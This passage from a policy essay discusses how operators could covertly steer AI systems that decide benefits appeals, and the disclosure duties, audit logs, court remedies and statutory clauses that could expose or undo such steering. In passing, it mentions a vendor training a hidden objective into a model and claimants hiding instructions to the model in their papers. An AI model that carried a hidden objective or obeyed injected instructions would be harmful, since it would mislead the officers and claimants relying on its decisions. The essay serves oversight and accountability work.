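The version will have refused about 13,130 appeals. At 40 minutes each, the ten officers would need 22 weeks to decide them all by hand. They would need just over a week for the 780 back-injury refusals, plus time for a smaller number of other cases identified by the replay. Limiting the review to these cases is safe only if investigators know what the steering did. If the vendor trained a hidden objective into the model and nobody can tell which cases it affected, officers should redecide every refusal, however long it takes.

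Wrongful grants are harder to correct. The claimant has probably spent the money, so the agency should normally let her keep it unless she was at fault, for example by arranging the favour. If an employer had to pay because of a steered grant, it should also get a new decision, after both sides have been heard.

Courts are wary of reopening settled cases, as the ruling against Iceland showed. The argument for finality is weaker here because most of these cases involve only a claimant and the state, and the state's own agency caused the fault. None of the studies above measured how automatic reopening works in practice, so the main argument for it is that it would help 130 people instead of 13.

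Automatic reopening also removes much of an operator's gain from steering, because the agency must eventually pay the benefits it withheld. That gives the agency a strong motive to get rid of the evidence. The audit office should therefore hold copies of the claimants' papers, the receipts and every version of the system for as long as a case can be reopened.

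## Disclosure duties and legal remedies

An operator that is steering its own system won't voluntarily preserve the evidence or reopen the cases, so the law has to require it to do both. The people affected also have to learn enough to use the law.

### Publishing the system prompt

The simplest disclosure duty would require operators to publish their system prompts, as xAI promised to do in May 2025. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urges governments to consider requiring this. Editing the prompt is the easiest way to bias a model, and publishing it would let anyone see the edits. The group also wants companies to publish the "model spec", which sets out the values they train a model to follow, because a patient company could train a bias into the model without changing the prompt. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* also calls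 for version histories, and for disclosure whenever a company manually adjusts a model in response to the news or an executive's wishes.

A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that regulators, investors and journalists punish lies more harshly than silence, and that a company caught with a secret spec would at least face charges of securities fraud. That answer is reasonable for a company with shareholders, but the benefits agency has none, so posting a false prompt on its website might carry no penalty unless the legislature creates one.

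Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that prompts should not be the main evidence that a model is safe. Their research found that prompts guarantee little about behaviour, because an instruction's effect can vary with its phrasing, the length of the surrounding text and the model. They warn against certifying how a model is intended to behave instead of how it performs. A regulator might approve well-written instructions that the model doesn't follow, while the operator steers it through further training.

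The objection is strong for safety testing but weaker for covert steering, where intent is much of what an investigator needs to prove. If the benefits agency's prompt includes a line giving doctors' reports limited weight in back-injury cases, that line is evidence that somebody tried to disadvantage those claimants, even if the model often ignores it. A clean prompt proves very little, because it leaves out the threshold, the library, the routing rules and anything trained into the model, and without attestation readers can't tell whether it is the prompt in use. Neumann and colleagues want prompt records to include versions, reasons, approvers and tests of how reliably each instruction works. The agency's change log already has most of this but should add the tests.

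### What an operator may withhold

The AI Futures Project accepts that companies should black out dangerous passages, such as a list of bomb-making methods, if they explain the redaction and why the public should trust it. An outside expert body could confirm that the redacted passage contains only dangerous material. The benefits agency could redact its rules for spotting forged medical reports on the same conditions.

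Redacted passages are also an obvious place to hide steering. An instruction to distrust reports from a certain clinic could pass as fraud control even if its real purpose was to defeat claims by that clinic's patients. The audit office and the tribunal, which see the full text anyway, should check each withheld passage for steering. The agency should publish the subject and length of each passage and justify the redaction again each year.

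Security is a better reason to delay publishing the prompt than to keep it secret permanently. A claimant who knows the prompt might find it easier to hide instructions to the model in her papers. The agency could withhold the prompt while engineers fix that weakness, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy for long, since Grok's users extracted its prompt without permission.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

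The EU's AI Act contains detailed duties for operators, but the main ones don't apply yet. The Act classes software as high-risk if public bodies use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits or if it helps judges research and apply the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency installed its system in November 2027 and avoided major redesigns, it could decide about 139,000 appeals between December 2027 and August 2030 without meeting the requirements.

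The logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Under the rules for operators, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must:

- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
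- tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them
- refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU's public register

Neither article requires a tamper-evident log, so the agency's IT staff could rewrite the log without breaching the logging rule itself. The six-month retention period is also too short. If the audit office discovered the line about back injuries after 26 weeks, the agency could already be deleting the logs of the first refusals.

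According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act then treats the system as new and requires a fresh assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, shows that it can be unclear whether a change counts. In one example, a retailer's staff use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights in a recruitment tool and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may shift even though nobody has touched the code or the training data. It is also uncertain whether a change counts when a vendor swaps the underlying model. Schnurr notes that a provider can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and so how many later changes it covers. In June 2026 the Commission was still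 preparing guidelines.

Raising the benefits agency's threshold from 60 to 65 would fall into this grey area. The line about back injuries might count as a substantial modification, since one of the criteria Schnurr suggests is a significant effect on bias, but a favour for one named party almost certainly wouldn't. Even a change that clearly counts may get no outside scrutiny, because the Act lets providers of benefits systems assess their own compliance. An operator that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider, so the agency would assess the system it had steered.

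The July amendments let equality bodies and other rights authorities obtain documents through the regulator that enforces the Act. If necessary, the regulator must request them from the operator. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency might pay nothing.

### The claimant's rights in Europe

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the July amendments did not change that date. But the rules defining high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so an operator could argue that no system yet qualifies. An accurate explanation may also omit the most important fact. For example,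 an operator could say "Your evidence scored 63 and the threshold is 65" without revealing that the threshold used to be 60.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that have serious effects and are based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such decisions, people generally have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Having an officer sign every decision may not exempt the benefits agency, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. If officers override 2% of drafts, the published override rate could help a claimant argue that the drafts are also automated decisions.

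In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the court or data protection authority, which decides what she may see. A tribunal could handle a secret prompt the same way.

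These protections may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised a Commission proposal to replace Article 22's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with a weaker rule. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments then had to negotiate with Parliament.

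### The White House memoranda

In the United States, the White House budget office directs how federal agencies use and buy AI. On 3 April 2025 it replaced the previous administration's memoranda with M-25-21, on use, and M-25-22, on purchasing (Department of Energy letter, 2026). M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices or stop using any system that lacked them. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice, and someone whose claim is refused probably couldn't enforce the memorandum in court.

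A third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires every new federal contract for a language model to include two principles. Under "truth-seeking", the model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

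The exception for judgments the user can see comes close to a rule against covert steering, but it seems to protect the wrong person. The user of an appeals system is the officer, so a slant shown to the officer but hidden from the claimant could satisfy the rule. Agencies must request basic documents from vendors and may also ask for system prompts, filters and changes made by resellers, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to show them to the public. Vought also lets agencies ask about tools for adding their own instructions to the vendor's prompt, but doesn't require them to publish what they add.

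### When the buyer dictates the model's leanings

The memorandum lets the government judge whether the models it buys are neutral. If a vendor refuses to correct what an agency considers a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Neumann and colleagues doubt that "ideologically neutral" has a stable meaning. They ask whether developers would have to mention certain terms to the model or avoid them, and warn that such rules could in extreme cases lead to misinformation or censorship. A vendor with a large contract at stake has reason to train its model to give the answers officials seem to want. The agency might then use that model to decide disputes between citizens and the government.

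A government can fairly refuse to buy a partisan tool, and some of the suggested evidence is sensible, such as testing the model with paired questions on political topics. The memorandum is public and applies to all vendors, so it is not itself covert steering. The risk is in how officials enforce it, because a private complaint could lead a vendor to shift its model in any direction. Agencies should therefore have to publish each complaint and the change the vendor made in response, and a body outside the executive should settle disagreements.

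### Whether a new threshold needs public notice

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires US agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments before adopting them. It exempts interpretive rules, policy statements, internal procedures and matters relating to public benefits. The health department waived the benefits exemption in 1971 but reclaimed it in 2025. A federal benefits agency could therefore often change its threshold without notice, unless another statute forbids it.

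Courts have sometimes required agencies to give notice when they change formulas. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court required notice for parole guidelines that used a table and a score to set the usual time in prison. In *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a change to a hospital payment formula that Medicare officials had announced in a spreadsheet on a website. It ruled that the change required notice and comment under Medicare's own statute, which has no exemption for benefits. Arkansas's human services department replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm in a case about whether the department had properly announced the change.

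None of these cases involved a language model, but raising a threshold from 60 to 65 closely resembles them because it changes who qualifies. The line about back injuries is a harder case because the agency would call it guidance on weighing evidence. Congress could settle the question by requiring notice of any change to the configuration of a system that decides benefits.

### Britain's records and its secret detention policy

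British government policy requires central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, each record describes the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight. But the duty isn't statutory, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made the standard mandatory. Such a general description also wouldn't reveal a new threshold or a sentence added to a prompt.

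British case law offers stronger protection. From 2006 to 2008 the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but officials secretly applied a near-total ban on release. In *Lumba* (2011), the Supreme Court held that detaining people under the secret policy was unlawful, because people must be able to know the policy in order to challenge a decision made under it. The two claimants received only £1 each, since officials could lawfully have detained them anyway. The case closely resembles that of ICE's software, and a British court would probably find the minister's unpublished order at the benefits agency unlawful.

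### Getting steering into court

The best American precedent also involves a secret rule. Around 1980 the Social Security Administration was refusing disability benefits to many people with mental illness under an internal policy that contradicted its own regulations. Officials presumed that anyone whose illness did not match a list of severe conditions could do unskilled work. New York City and New York State sued, along with some of the claimants. In *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order to reopen the cases. The order covered people who had missed the 60-day deadline for going to court, because the agency's secrecy had kept them from knowing they had a claim.

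To have standing in a US federal court, a person must show a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The warehouse worker can do this easily if she learns that she scored 63 and that the threshold had moved. A back-injury claimant has more trouble. The benefits agency refuses 30 of the 50 back-injury appeals each week and would have refused 25 without the line in the prompt, so a refused claimant has a one-in-six chance of having lost because of that line. That would not satisfy a judge who wanted proof that the line more likely than not caused her refusal.

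There are two ways to help a claimant who cannot prove that a change to the system affected her appeal. If someone has preserved the earlier version of the system, an expert can run her appeal through it. Alternatively, the legislature can give claimants a right to notice and approval of changes. American courts relax the usual test when an agency skips a procedure that protects a person's concrete interest, so she would not have to prove that the procedure would have changed the result.

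Legal charities find it harder to sue in their own name in the US, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation can't gain standing merely by spending money to oppose a policy. British courts allow such challenges more readily, but they must normally begin within three months, and a change could easily stay hidden for longer. A statute should make the time limit run from the date the operator discloses the change.

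Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the researchers who wanted ICE's scoring rules had to sue for them. The Act also requires agencies to make available staff instructions that affect the public. It limits their power to rely on unpublished instructions against someone who had no notice of them. A lawyer could argue that a system prompt is a staff instruction. The agency would answer that software isn't staff, and might also claim the exemptions for trade secrets, internal deliberations or law-enforcement methods.

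Judges usually review only the record the agency has compiled. They can allow further investigation if there are strong signs of bad faith, as happened when the Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for the question as contrived. A claimant's lawyer should ask for every version in force during the relevant period, the list of people with editing rights, the agency's messages to the vendor and all test results. If the line about back injuries is logged as "clearer wording" but an email shows another purpose, the false entry may be the strongest evidence in the case.

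### Protecting the people who report it

An engineer who installs a prompt that covertly steers an AI system may be the only person outside the plan who sees it. US law protects federal employees from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or an abuse of authority, and it protects contractors' staff in a similar way. The AI Futures Project supports a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and suggests rewarding people who expose a secret spec. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower rules to reports of violations of the Act.

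Whistleblower laws don't fit covert steering well. An engineer who sees "full" changed to "limited" can't easily tell whether a minister lawfully ordered it. In the US, the president may also be able to dismiss the officials who enforce federal employees' protection. A statute should protect anyone who tells the audit office that a change bypassed the log or the standards board, whether or not the change turns out to be lawful, because an engineer can see that a signature is missing without knowing any administrative law.

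Financial penalties may influence vendors more. Vought tells agencies to make the "unbiased AI" requirements material to payment. Under the False Claims Act, a vendor that knowingly charges the government while hiding the breach of a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss, and an insider who sues on the government's behalf can receive a share. A contract could likewise make supplying the approved version of an AI system material to payment. This would help little if the agency itself had ordered the vendor to supply a different version, because the government can usually have an insider's suit dismissed.

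### What a court can order

A US court can set aside an unlawful agency action, which normally brings the earlier rule back into force. For an AI system, that means restoring the last approved version, which requires a preserved copy. Judges sometimes leave an unlawful rule in place while the agency fixes it, to avoid disruption. Leaving a steered version in place would be a poor choice, because five more people would lose their benefits with every week of delay at the benefits agency.

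Following *Bowen*, a court could also reopen the cases of everyone the steered version refused, not just those of the named plaintiffs. But the operator may return to its earlier practice, as ICE's New York office appears to have done after the settlement of *Velesaca v. Decker*. A court should therefore order regular reports on outcomes, with an outside monitor to check them.

Courts rarely hold officials personally liable. The US Supreme Court has made it very hard to win damages from individual federal officials for constitutional violations, and state officials often have immunity unless they broke clearly established law. English law allows a claim for misfeasance in public office, but the claimant must prove bad faith. A legislature would do better to penalise acts that leave a trace, such as making a false log entry, running an unapproved version or deleting a preserved copy. A prosecutor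 could prove any of these without establishing the official's motive.

### Specimen duties for a statute and a contract

These clauses are written for the benefits agency and could be adapted to other operators.

| Duty | Statute binding the operator | Contract with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator shall publish each proposed change to the model or configuration ten working days before it takes effect, with its legal basis and its expected effect on outcomes, overall and for every group it mentions. For an emergency change, it shall publish the notice the same day. | The vendor shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its hosting, and shall not install it without written approval. |
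| Version history | The operator shall record every version in a public, tamper-evident log and print the version's identifier on each decision. It may withhold text only with the audit office's written consent, which lapses after a year. | The vendor shall supply a hash and an exact release number for each version. |
| Preserved copies | The operator shall deposit a working copy of every version, with its decision records, with the audit office. The office shall keep them for ten years, or for as long as a case can be reopened if that is longer. | The vendor shall deposit the model with an independent custodian, or keep every release available to the auditor for the same period. |
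| Audit access | The audit office may inspect any part of the system without warning, put test cases into the live queue and question staff in private. | The vendor shall give the auditor the same access, including to records of training, and may not plead confidentiality against the auditor. |
| Remedy | A person refused by a version that lacked notice or approval is entitled to a new decision, without proving that the result would have differed. Time limits run from the day the operator discloses the fault. | The vendor shall pay for the new decisions if it caused the fault. |
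| Penalties | Anyone who knowingly runs an unapproved version, falsifies the log, destroys a copy or punishes a person for reporting these acts commits an offence. | Supplying the approved version is material to payment. A breach allows the operator to terminate the contract and recover its fees. |

The notice clause has no exemption for minor changes, because a prompt edit that harms five people a week would look minor in the totals. The clause will therefore produce many notices, particularly for the library. The operator could publish routine additions in a weekly batch, as long as the batch appears before any of them takes effect.

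The penalties fall on individuals because a fine on the agency would come out of public money and might reduce the budget for benefits. Someone outside the agency also has to be able to enforce them. If only the justice ministry could prosecute, a minister who ordered the steering could ask a colleague to drop the case. Where the constitution allows it, the audit office should be able to appoint its own prosecutor. Claimants should also be able to ask a court directly for the new decision and the restored version.
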